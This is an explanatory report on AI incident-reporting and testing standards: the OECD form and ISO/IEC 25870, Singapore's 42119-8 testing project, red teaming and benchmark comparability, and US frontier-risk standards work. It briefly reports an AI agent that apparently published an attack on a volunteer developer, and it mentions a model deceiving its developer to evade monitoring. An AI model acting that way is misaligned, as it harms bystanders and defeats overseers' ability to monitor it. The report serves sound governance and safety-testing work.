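| How the AI system relates to the incident* | Direct cause, or intentional misuse if a person ordered the post | Uncertain |
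| Submitter* | Affected stakeholder | Known |
| Date of first known occurrence | The day of the post, in February 2026 | Known |
| Supporting material* | The blog post and the public discussion of the code | Known |
| Name and version of the system | An agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw; model unknown | Uncertain |
| Organisation that developed or deployed it | Unknown | Uncertain |
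| Severity* | Incident, or hazard if the post did no damage | Uncertain |
| Harm type* | Reputational | Known |
| Affected stakeholder | Other: volunteer software developer | Known |
| Link to the AI model | Possible | Uncertain |
| Maximum autonomy level | High, unless a person approved the post | Uncertain |

Shambaugh could have filled in all seven mandatory fields on the first day, but he would have had to guess at two of them because he did not know who ran the agent or which model it used. An anonymous person later came forward as the operator and said that the agent had switched between models from several companies. Even then, the answer to "name and version" would have been a list of models that did not make clear which was responsible.

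Participants at a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025 noted that investigators often cannot determine which system was involved in an incident or how it had been modified, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026).

The OECD framework makes the difficult fields optional so that victims and bystanders who don't know the answers can still submit a report. But this means a valid report may omit the system, its developer, the date and the country. If Shambaugh and one of his readers had each reported the blog post with only the mandatory fields, a database could easily have counted two incidents. The framework also has no field, among its 29, for marking an answer as provisional. Reporters have to explain any doubts in free text, which a computer counting the "direct cause" answers would miss.

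The OECD will have a chance to find such weaknesses in practice. Its AI Incidents Monitor has so far collected cases from news media, and the OECD plans to add incidents that stakeholders submit.

### Who can use the format, and for what

The proposal was for a document that any type of organisation could use, including companies, public agencies and non-profits. The working draft has similar wording but refers to organisations that provide or use products or services with AI. Neither version mentions private individuals, even though the OECD form has an option for affected people and the proposal refers to reporting "by all stakeholders". This omission may not matter much, because an authority that adopts the format can put it on a public website and accept reports from anyone.

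Garris's draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", with a note that this covers near misses. The OECD calls an event an "AI incident" only if it leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" if it could plausibly do so. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, the OECD would call it a hazard and SC 42 would call it an incident.

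A drawback of SC 42's combined definition is that a headline such as "AI incidents double" would mean something different under it than under the OECD's terms, even if both organisations used the same reports. The combined definition may also be narrower in one respect, because the OECD's hazard can be a "circumstance" as well as an event. A dangerous flaw that a researcher finds before it has affected anything fits the OECD's wording better.

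Nor does the reporter have to prove that the AI system caused the event. The proposal leaves that question to an investigation by the appropriate authority. The OECD form only asks for the reporter's view of the connection and offers six categories:

- direct cause
- contributing factor
- failure to act
- overreliance or intentional misuse
- human error
- failure to comply with legal frameworks

More than one can apply. In the hospital example, the system would be the direct cause of the wrong recommendation, and overreliance would also apply if the nurse had followed it without checking.

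Requiring proof would exclude most early reports, because the developer usually holds the evidence. American systems for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices, which Garris's project has studied, also accept reports without proof. A database of such reports contains allegations as well as established facts, so its totals are not a reliable measure of how often AI causes harm.

### How the ISO/IEC draft differs from the OECD framework

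The OECD built its framework from four sources: its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incidents monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. These contained 88 possible criteria. The OECD kept 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that filled gaps. SC 42 has since expanded the list.

| | OECD framework, 2025 | ISO/IEC 25870 working draft, May 2026 |
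|---|---|---|
| Number of fields | 29, of which seven are mandatory | 36 |
| Groups of fields | Eight | Five: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis, other |
| Largest group | Incident metadata, with nine fields | Incident information, which describes the harm |
| Event that could have caused harm | Hazard | Incident |
| Connection to other standards | OECD classification and AI principles | ISO/IEC standards on AI risk management, management systems and impact assessment |

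According to Garris, the guiding principle is to stay backward compatible with the OECD framework, so someone with a completed OECD report should be able to transfer all the answers to the new format. Transferring a report the other way would lose some information because the new format has seven more fields. The draft aims for a "minimally sufficient set" of elements, which is slightly at odds with making the list a quarter longer.

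Some of the growth probably comes from the project's comparison with other reporting schemes, which covered systems for software vulnerabilities, medical devices and unsafe consumer products, as well as the EU AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53. Garris presents the new format as a complement to these, adding a description of the AI system and a fuller account of the harm. For example, a hospital could file its usual medical device report and attach the AI details.

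The OECD's incident framework went through SC 42 as an ordinary proposal, so WG 1's experts were free to reorganise it, whereas the Green Software Foundation's carbon specification came in through the PAS route and hardly changed. The ordinary process was slower and gave the OECD less control, but national bodies have worked on the resulting text themselves.

### The format and the duty to report

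A reporting format determines what a report contains, but only a reporting duty requires anyone to write one. The two are easy to confuse because laws often create both at once.

According to Garris, ISO/IEC 25870 will not cover who is responsible for reporting, to whom they report, which criteria make an incident reportable, or how an organisation should design or run a reporting system. Deadlines and penalties are also part of the duty to report rather than the format. A company could therefore adopt the format in full and never report an incident to anyone outside the company.

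It is sensible for a common format to leave out rules on when a developer must notify a government. To set such rules, SC 42 would have to settle a political question on which its members' laws differ. The same fields can serve a mandatory report to a regulator, a voluntary report by a company and a complaint from a member of the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a set of standard components for mandatory reporting that can also inform voluntary and citizen reports.

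NIST's *AI Incident Management* announces two areas of work, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and one on responding to misuse and malfunction. It lists ISO/IEC 25870 among existing resources, although the standard was only a working draft.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, show how much is left to legislation. The EU column covers the Article 73 reporting duty for high-risk systems, which will matter mainly once the postponed rules for those systems apply.

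| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| How fast | At most 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
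| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Mainly harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen model weights, and certain deception of the developer by its own model |

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

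Article 73 is stricter about causation than the format. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within the deadline. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. ISO/IEC 25870 could supply the fields for both versions, but a provider could not determine from the entry "possible contributing factor" whether the link is likely enough to require a report.

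### Would a shared format make reports comparable?

The proposal promises data that are comparable and interoperable across countries. Whether that holds depends on what someone wants to compare.

A common format could realistically help authorities link individual reports. If a Spanish authority and a Californian one both receive reports about the same model, common fields for the system's name, the type of harm and the level of autonomy would make the connection much easier to notice.

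Incident counts are hard to compare when countries have different reporting rules. Suppose that two countries each have 100 AI incidents in a year, of which 5 cause serious harm, 15 cause minor harm and 80 are near misses. The first country requires reports only of serious harm and receives 5. The second requires reports of all incidents and receives 100. Judged by total reports, the second country looks 20 times as dangerous. If both use a common severity field, an analyst can compare only the serious incidents and find 5 in each country. A common format can't supply the 95 reports that the first country didn't require, so the minor-harm incidents and near misses still can't be compared.

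Both countries can compare even serious incidents only if they use the same threshold for "serious". The OECD offers five levels, from hazard to disaster, but two reporters may still label the same event differently, one as an "incident" and the other as a "serious incident". OpenAI's call for common severity levels addresses this inconsistency.

In this example, everything the first country collects also reaches the second, but the EU and Californian duties each cover incidents that the other does not. If a high-risk system that ranks emergency calls by urgency contributes to a single caller's death, its European provider must report the incident, but SB 53 would normally not apply. If an advanced model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must tell California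 even if nobody is harmed. The same event would not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. Shambaugh's case would probably trigger neither duty, though it fits the OECD form well.

Two authorities with identical forms would thus collect reports about largely different events. From 2027, California must publish an annual anonymised summary of its reports, but a reader who compared its total with a European one would learn almost nothing about which place has safer AI. The OECD's fields would also not show which developers the Californian law covers, because none of them records training compute.

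Definitions also vary outside the law. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the AI Incident Database, which accepts alleged harm and near harm, with AIAAIC, another collection, which considers events that have become public. A near miss that a company kept secret could meet the first definition but not the second. Participants at the December 2025 meeting also disagreed about deliberate misuse and about gradual effects such as job losses, which have no single event to report. A broad definition with graduated duties gained notable support there, but not consensus. Under this approach, reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses.

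That combination would suit ISO/IEC 25870, whose definition is broad. A regulator could adopt the definition and all 36 fields, then use the severity field to set its threshold. Reports from two regulators that did this would be comparable above the higher of their thresholds, if both covered the same kinds of developers and systems.

Other formats could become the common one, however. California's law already specifies a short report giving the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The European Commission published a draft template for serious incidents on 26 September 2025, according to RadarFirst's *Special Considerations* (2026). ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published a format called the AI Common Incident Expression, which includes a clause on the EU AI Act.

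SC 42 warned in its proposal that aligning different forms afterwards would be difficult. Its working group will have to do some of that work anyway, because its target date is October 2027. The most useful addition for regulators would be a table matching the common format's fields to the questions on the EU and Californian forms, so that a company could describe an incident once and send the relevant parts to each authority.

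## Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

In spring 2025, while SC 42's members were voting on the OECD's incident format, they were also voting on how to test chatbots and other systems that write text. The second ballot led to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a project that aims to make test results, including safety results, comparable between laboratories. Singapore says it made the proposal, which it traces to testing tools its government had developed.

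### From a national toolkit to an ISO/IEC project

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's agency for the technology and media industries, began with AI Verify, a software toolkit for checking AI systems against governance principles. In 2023 it opened a "sandbox", a programme in which companies try out tests together, to extend AI Verify to generative AI. In *Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox*, IMDA invited model developers, app developers and independent testers to take part. The AI Verify Foundation, which develops the tools with outside contributors, already existed by then.

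In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched an assurance pilot, according to GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (2025). It brought testing companies together with organisations that already used generative AI. The findings became the basis for a starter kit for testing generative AI applications, which Singapore announced on 29 May in PR Newswire's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025).

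The Global AI Assurance Sandbox followed in July. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the sandbox's eleven governance principles map to NIST's risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Hiroshima Process code, an international code of conduct for AI developers. The mapping made it easier for Singapore to present its domestic tests as a contribution to international work.

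Singapore also had a short path to SC 42. Its national body at ISO, Enterprise Singapore, is another government agency, so the government did not have to persuade a private organisation to act for it, as an American agency would have to persuade ANSI.

### The order of events

On 20 April 2026, the first day of an SC 42 plenary in Singapore, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore announced that Singapore "has put forward a new international standard" (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates the proposal to the same day (*International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems*, 2026).

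SC 42's members finished voting on the proposal ten months before the announcement. According to the stage record in ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, the ballot closed on 10 June 2025. Even an eight-week ballot would have had to open by 15 April 2025, a year before the announcement. DIN lists 12 September 2025 as the project's start date.

This fits the account of MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. SC 42 held its Sydney plenary between the Delhi meeting of April 2025 and the Singapore meeting. MLCommons described its work on the project in the month after the Sydney plenary, when the project was already under way. Singapore's release publicized an existing project and was timed for a meeting that Singapore was hosting.

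| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | SC 42 creates the 42119 series on testing AI |
| February 2025 | Singapore launches its assurance pilot |
| 29 May 2025 | Singapore announces the starter kit |
| 10 June 2025 | The ballot on 42119-8 closes |
| July 2025 | Singapore opens the assurance sandbox |
| 12 September 2025 | The 42119-8 project begins |
| Late 2025 | MLCommons reports that it is contributing |
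| 20 April 2026 | Singapore announces the proposal |

The dates also qualify Singapore's statement that the standard builds on the toolkit, the starter kit and the sandbox. The proposal had already gone to the members when the starter kit came out, and the sandbox opened after the vote. Both could have influenced the later drafting, but the original idea more likely came from the toolkit and the early months of the pilot.

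Singapore says it wrote the proposal, but the public ballot records do not name a proposer. The claim is plausible, partly because SC 42's other members would have noticed a false one at the plenary. The idea does not seem to have come from the committee's own long-term planning. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), circulated that September, still assigns the number 42119-8 to a different topic, the testing of systems that keep learning after release, which the responsible group had put at least five years away.

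The agencies call 42119-8 the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, but it is a draft Technical Specification rather than an International Standard. ITU-T had published criteria for assessing foundation models in 2025, so 42119-8 is first only if "of its kind" is read narrowly.

### What a tester would do and report

The working draft is not public, but the proposal outlines it. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers only systems that take written prompts and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. According to the proposal, methods for assessing these systems are fragmented, and testers apply them inconsistently.

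A tester would combine several methods. In benchmarking, the tester gives the system a set of prompts, usually a fixed one, and scores the answers against criteria set in advance. In red teaming, people or other models adapt their attacks as they learn what makes the system misbehave. The proposal covers only attacks made through prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model.

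Two other projects would supply part of the method. The first, 42119-7, gives guidance on red teaming for any kind of AI. SC 42 registered it on 15 April 2025, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. The second, ISO/IEC 23282, covers the evaluation of systems that process language. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 23282* shows that the standard will include requirements on how to implement its metrics. The proposers of 42119-8 planned to refer to 23282 instead of writing competing rules.

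For a second laboratory to repeat a benchmark, the test report would need to include at least:

- the version of the system, with its settings, filters and any hidden instructions
- the prompts, or access to them
- the number of answers collected for each prompt
- the grader, its instructions and its known error rate
- the rule for turning individual grades into a final score

42119-8 may not make all of this mandatory. Its scope covers both requirements and guidance, but describes the documentation part as "best practices". A tester could therefore follow the specification and still omit something another laboratory needs.

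Red teaming is harder to repeat. A second team can replay the successful attacks but can't reproduce the ingenuity of the people who found them, and the developer may have blocked those prompts by then. A useful report would at least give the team's size, skills, time and number of attempts, so that a reader can tell a thorough search that found nothing from a brief one.

### Two reports on the same chatbot

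For example, a bank's chatbot might be forbidden to help with fraud but still do so in response to 1 per cent of plain requests and 10 per cent of requests disguised as something harmless, such as a scene for a film. Laboratory A sends 900 plain requests and 100 disguised ones, collects one answer to each, finds 19 forbidden answers and reports a failure rate of 1.9 per cent.

Laboratory B tests the same version of the chatbot and reports 30.3 per cent. Three differences in method account for the gap:

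| Method, with each change added to the previous ones | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| Laboratory A: 900 plain and 100 disguised prompts, one answer each, no grading errors | 1.9% |
| 500 plain and 500 disguised prompts | 5.5% |
| Five answers per prompt, and the prompt fails if any answer is forbidden | 22.9% |
| The grader also flags 2 per cent of harmless answers by mistake (Laboratory B) | 30.3% |

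The change in sampling has the largest effect. The chance that all five answers to a disguised prompt are acceptable is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so about 41 per cent of these prompts now fail instead of 10 per cent. This assumes that the answers vary independently. If the chatbot always failed on the same prompts and never on the others, asking five times would change nothing. Readers with only the two headline figures can't tell which is the case, so they can't convert one into the other.

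If Laboratory B published every grade with the type of prompt, a reader could undo the first two differences by recalculating. Both laboratories would have to grade a shared sample of answers to deal with the third difference.

Documentation alone would not make the two headline figures comparable. A third laboratory could follow B's report exactly and get about 30 per cent, but that result still could not be compared with A's 1.9. The laboratories would have to use the same mix of prompts and the same counting rule, and the proposal rules out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. Singapore expects 42119-8 to improve both reproducibility and comparability, but as proposed it would improve reproducibility far more.

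Leaving out a minimum number of prompts also means that two testers could truthfully report "no failures found" when their tests rule out very different failure rates. If a tester sends 50 prompts and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 1,000 prompts and no failures, the upper limit is 0.3 per cent.

### MLCommons: a voice without a vote

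MLCommons is a non-profit best known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to specialised medical or legal advice. The AI Verify Foundation is a partner in AILuminate, so MLCommons and Singapore's testing programme are also linked outside SC 42.

SC 42 approved a category A liaison with MLCommons in October 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). MLCommons can therefore contribute to the drafting, but it had no vote on the proposal for 42119-8 and will have none on the finished text. SC 42 had 49 participating members in 2025, and if all of them voted, approval would require 33 votes in favor.

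Members of MLCommons can still influence the vote indirectly. MLCommons encourages them to join the work through their national standards bodies, citing the truism that "standards are made by those in the room". An engineer from a member company could then help form a country's position.

MLCommons offers SC 42 practical experience of designing benchmarks and keeping them useful as models improve. It describes 42119-8 mainly as a project on what makes a good benchmark. The scope that SC 42's members voted on names red teaming but not benchmarking, which appears only in the justification. By April 2026, Singapore was listing benchmarking first. The emphasis seems to have shifted, perhaps because 42119-7 already deals with red teaming, though MLCommons's arrival may also have contributed.

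MLCommons says that two other parts of the series, 42119-2 and 42119-3, also cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing methods. Part 2 explains how to use testing techniques over the life of an AI system and was under publication in August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*. Part 3 covers verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. These citations do not oblige anyone to run the benchmarks, but a buyer who wants a recognised test will probably start with those named in an ISO/IEC document.

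AILuminate shows how hard it is to make tests repeatable. MLCommons hides some of the prompts so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outside laboratories from repeating the official test without MLCommons. It grades a system by comparing its number of violations with that of reference models, chosen from the best open models with up to 15 billion parameters. If a system breaks the rules in 0.8 per cent of its answers and the reference models do so in 1 per cent, the system is better than the references. If a later edition uses reference models that break the rules in only 0.4 per cent of answers, the unchanged system would have twice the references' rate, so a report that gave its grade without the edition would mislead readers.

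### What Singapore gains

Singapore presents itself as a small country that leads in AI adoption and needs globally recognised standards for safe deployment, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026). It also has a practical reason to seek an international standard, because its market is too small to make foreign developers adopt its tests. The EU can attach conditions to a much larger market, and the United States has NIST, which has its own testing draft. In SC 42, however, Singapore and the United States have one vote each, and a well-prepared proposal gives Singapore more influence over the text than its size would suggest.

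If 42119-8 ends up close to Singapore's methods, companies that already test under them will have less to change when foreign customers ask for testing under the standard. Singapore's testing firms would also gain a wider market. Enterprise Singapore already runs a national adoption and accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, so it has experience building domestic services on an international standard.

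Hosting the plenary helped Singapore spread these ideas. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend, and IMDA and Enterprise Singapore arranged several events around the meeting. With ANSI, they offered training for standards experts from other Southeast Asian (ASEAN) countries. ISO ran a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries, and the AI Verify Foundation held panels on putting standards into practice, including through Singapore's sandbox. These events address a shortage of expertise and introduce Singapore's approach to people whose national bodies may later vote on it.

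### Methods that models may outgrow

Galvez (2026) reported in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* that officials at the plenary warned that standards must keep pace with technological change. The scope of 42119-8 already looks narrow because it covers text in and text out, while many newer systems also use software tools and act on a user's behalf. In the Matplotlib case, a prompt test might have shown that the agent's model would write an attack on a volunteer, but it would not have shown whether the agent would publish one unprompted. The 2025 roadmap for the series lists possible parts on topics such as continuous learning and testing tools, but none on agents.

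Leaving out fixed numbers helps keep the text from becoming outdated. The details that change fastest, such as prompts, graders and thresholds, will remain in benchmarks that a consortium can update without asking SC 42. This is practical, but it gives the benchmarks' owners more power. Testers would soon be using outdated prompts if a standard required a particular edition of a benchmark, but if it required the current edition, the consortium could change the test without any country voting on it.

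SC 42 would do well to keep citing benchmarks only as examples, which avoids both problems. Standardizing the contents of a good test report is safer. The committee could require testers to record the system version, the sampling and the grader's error rate with little risk, because they will still need to record these when today's prompts have become useless.

SC 42's record on speed is not encouraging. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee approved a Technical Report on benchmarking in April 2023. Although the report is purely informative, it did not come out until July 2026, more than three years later, as ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026).

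In June 2026, ISO listed 42119-8, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, at stage 20.00, the working-draft stage. DIN still showed it as an approved work item in July. JWG 2, a joint working group with JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee, is drafting the standard. If the project took the full 36 months the current rules allow, counted from September 2025, it would finish in September 2028.

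## Frontier AI risk management in the United States standards system

Singapore took its testing proposal straight to SC 42, whereas a related American project began in the national standards system. ANSI announced the project in June 2026 as INCITS 594202x. Volunteers from companies and other organisations are to write a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. NIST, a federal agency, is also preparing texts on AI documentation and testing that it intends to give to standards bodies. Any of these could become an American proposal to SC 42, but none appears to have done so by November 2026.

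### The INCITS project

ANSI accredits organisations that write American standards, including the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS). ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice of 16 June, gives the new project's title as *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI* and invites industry, government, academia and civil society to take part.

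The framework will cover the full risk management lifecycle, from finding a risk to dealing with it. ANSI gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of the risks. The word "unique" in the title presumably excludes problems that frontier models share with ordinary software and older AI, such as biased hiring decisions.

ANSI does not name the proposer. The most likely source of the idea is the Frontier Model Forum, the developer-backed non-profit that also published the brief on counting training compute. ANSI quotes only two people: Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, and Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS's AI committee. ANSI also chose Meserole to moderate a session on the subject at its July summit in Denver, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Nine months before the notice, the Forum had asked NIST for separate guidance on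 testing such systems. This evidence does not prove that the Forum filed the proposal, and an INCITS member could have filed it with the Forum's support.

The project is at an early stage. INCITS was still looking for contributors in June 2026, and it does not appear to have released a draft for public comment by November. The "202x" in the project number is a placeholder for the year of publication.

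### Who can join and vote

Under ANSI's general rules, accredited bodies must admit anyone with a direct and material interest in a standard. INCITS committees charge a fee, and each member organisation has one vote. A small research group can therefore join on the same terms as a large developer, but the developer can much more easily pay staff to attend every meeting. People outside the committee can comment on the draft during public review, and the committee must respond to their objections.

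ANSI also limits how many votes any one interest group can have. By default, no group may hold a majority, and for safety-related standards no group may hold more than a third. If 30 organisations voted on the framework and 14 of them developed AI models, the developers would be within the default limit but would exceed the safety limit of ten votes.

ANSI's notice does not specify which limit applies. A framework for risks to public safety sounds safety-related, but INCITS mostly writes information technology standards, so the stricter limit may not apply. For critics who worry that developers will write their own rules, which limit applies is a more useful question than whose idea the framework was.

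### From an American standard to an ISO/IEC one

INCITS's AI committee is also the American mirror committee for SC 42 and prepares the positions ANSI takes there. Some of the people who write the frontier framework will therefore also help decide whether to offer it to SC 42.

If they want to make it an international project before it is finished, the steps are these:

1. The mirror committee agrees to recommend the topic to ANSI.
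2. ANSI, as the national body, submits a new work item proposal and can attach the American draft.
3. The proposal goes through SC 42's usual check and ballot.
4. If it passes, an SC 42 working group takes over the text, and experts from other countries can change any part of it.

If ANSI submitted the proposal in January 2027, an ordinary 12-week ballot would end in April at the earliest. A project that then used its full 36 months would finish in spring 2030. An extensive draft could shorten this timeline.

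ANSI could also wait until INCITS has published the standard and then use the new Adoption Process for finished documents. This would probably leave the original writers with more control, as the PAS route did for the Green Software Foundation, but SC 42 could not start until the standard was published.

On either route, ANSI would have to explain what the framework adds. SC 42's proposal for guidance on generative AI risks already mentioned weapons and malware, which are close to ANSI's examples. The framework would be easier to justify if it focused on topics that SC 42's guidance is less likely to cover, such as how a developer should set a capability threshold and what should happen when a model reaches it.

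The Frontier Model Forum would probably welcome an international version of the INCITS project. In its comments on NIST's testing outline, it recommended contributing guidance on advanced general-purpose AI to SC 42 so that practices would be compatible worldwide (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). However, that recommendation concerned NIST's draft, and no one has publicly committed to offering the INCITS project to SC 42.

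### What a frontier safety framework contains

The INCITS group can build on the frontier safety frameworks that many developers have already published. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), in late 2023 Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR wrote an introduction to such frameworks. By April 2025, the Forum counted 12 major developers that had published one.

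Most frameworks follow a similar sequence. The developer first names a few areas in which a model could contribute to a disaster, typically biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each area, it describes a threshold, a level of capability that would call for stronger protection. It then decides when to test for that capability, for example before a release or after a large increase in training compute. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework specifies safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

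A framework might set the threshold "can guide a person with basic scientific training through the production of a known pathogen". The developer might first check whether the model can solve the step where amateurs usually fail. If it can, the developer might have volunteers attempt a harmless substitute for the whole task, some with the model and some with only a search engine. If the group with the model did much better, that would suggest that the model has reached the threshold.

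Developers write these plans partly for capabilities that do not exist yet. The Forum considers this the main difference from traditional risk management, which mostly deals with known hazards. A car maker has decades of crash data, whereas a developer choosing a threshold for next year's model has very little evidence to base it on.

Outside rules have begun to influence the form of these documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a partly filled-in template for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice and secondarily on what developers had published. A company that starts from the template will produce a framework organised around European expectations, regardless of what INCITS later decides.

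The Frontier Model Forum has its own programme for making the frameworks more alike. *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists standardised evaluation protocols and reporting requirements among the programme's aims. The Forum's technical reports cover risk thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and third-party assessments. The INCITS text could naturally draw on these reports, but they describe practices on which the Forum's member companies already agree, so a standard that copied them would change little for those companies.

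### How the frameworks compare with ISO standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025) compares safety frameworks with international risk management standards to find where they agree, where they differ and where one could improve the other. The comparison followed a meeting convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The 23 authors' affiliations include Canada's national standards body and MLCommons, but no frontier developer.

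The two approaches share a basic logic. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, assesses it, compares the result with criteria it has set and acts if the risk is too high. Their strengths and weaknesses are almost opposites:

| | Developers' frameworks | International risk standards |
|---|---|---|
| What they offer | Capability thresholds, named risks, triggers for testing; sometimes incident reporting and outside assessment | Mature vocabulary, systematic identification and analysis of risks, checks on the whole risk management system |
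| What they often lack | A definition of risk, reasons for the chosen thresholds, a link from test results to likelihood and severity | Concrete instructions, a design suited to frontier AI, updates that keep up with the technology |

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, but this is hard to do. Even the definition of risk differs between the standards.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that two international standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A developer that delays a model because it might help attackers reduces risk under Guide 51, but may also create a risk under ISO 31000 because a competitor might release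 first.

Guide 51 is the better starting point for a standard on public safety. The 2026 paper similarly gives priority to Guide 51 for its content, though it takes its stages from ISO 31000. It leaves out risk transfer, such as insurance, because paying for damage does not prevent it.

A framework can base its safeguard requirements on test results without linking those results to risk. For example, it might require extra safeguards once a model completes a simulated cyberattack in at least half of its attempts. If Model A succeeds in 45 per cent of attempts and Model B in 55 per cent, only Model B needs the safeguards.

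To estimate the actual risk, the developer also has to know how many attackers would use the model, how often real defences would stop them and how much damage a successful attack would do. Assume 100 attacks a year, defences that stop 98 per cent of the attacks the model could otherwise complete, and damage of $10 million each:

Model A: 100 × 0.45 × 0.02 × $10 million = $9 million a year

Model B: 100 × 0.55 × 0.02 × $10 million = $11 million a year

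The two models fall on different sides of the threshold but carry similar risks. The effectiveness of the defences is a larger source of uncertainty than the test score. If the defences stopped only 90 per cent of attacks, Model A would cause $45 million of damage a year, four times as much as Model B in the original example, and would still need no extra safeguards.

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt a biological attack, and that multiplying guesses would make the result look more precise than it is. They can at least test a capability threshold. But a developer that cannot estimate the risk can still explain why it chose 50 per cent instead of 20 and what it assumes about attackers and defences. A standard could require that explanation without requiring a risk estimate.

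Existing standards also suit frontier models poorly because they require the developer to start from a product's intended use. This works for a medical device, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and the most serious harms would come from uses its developer forbids. Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The INCITS group will have to decide how long a list of these scenarios is sufficient.

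The 2026 paper sorts problems like these into three types: those on which experts have not reached agreement, those where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to do what everyone accepts. The distinction is useful for a standards committee, which can settle a conflict of terms by choosing a definition and can turn accepted good practice into a requirement, but cannot supply missing scientific evidence by voting.

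The paper omits recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable, although most risk management standards include both. It would therefore help INCITS less with deciding what developers should disclose than with thresholds and tests. Marta Ziosi led both Oxford papers and co-wrote the earlier interview study of standards experts, so the three works' similar conclusions do not independently confirm each other.

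### NIST's zero drafts

Under a pilot project that it presented in March 2025, NIST writes the first text of a standard, which it calls a "zero draft", and gives it to a standards organisation. NIST hopes this will solve two problems: AI standards take too long, and many people with relevant knowledge never take part in standards committees.

NIST first asks the public which topics matter most, then publishes a short outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. A standards organisation becomes involved only after that, when it receives the draft as a proposal that it can change or reject. Someone who cannot spend three years on a committee can therefore influence the text with a single e-mail, though NIST decides what to do with it.

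The agency chose two topics for the pilot. It considered two others, a map of AI concepts and technical measures for synthetic content, and may return to them if it extends the project.

The draft on documentation is further along. NIST released a full version in July 2026 under the title *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* and took comments until 16 September. The next version may be the last. The draft lists the fields that developers should or could include when they publish information about a model or dataset. Its original topic was transparency "among AI actors", such as a model developer and the company that builds a product on the model. The move to public documents brings the draft much closer to safety reporting.

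The draft is guidance because it uses "should" and "could", so a developer could leave out an inconvenient field without breaking any rule. This wording also means that SC 42 could not publish the draft as a Technical Report without removing the advice that makes it useful.

The testing draft started first but has fallen behind. In August 2026 it was still an outline, at least 11 months after NIST published it for comment. NIST describes the planned text as a general framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It will help organisations set their own requirements and choose suitable tests, but will not focus on particular methods. This avoids competing with projects such as Singapore's 42119-8.

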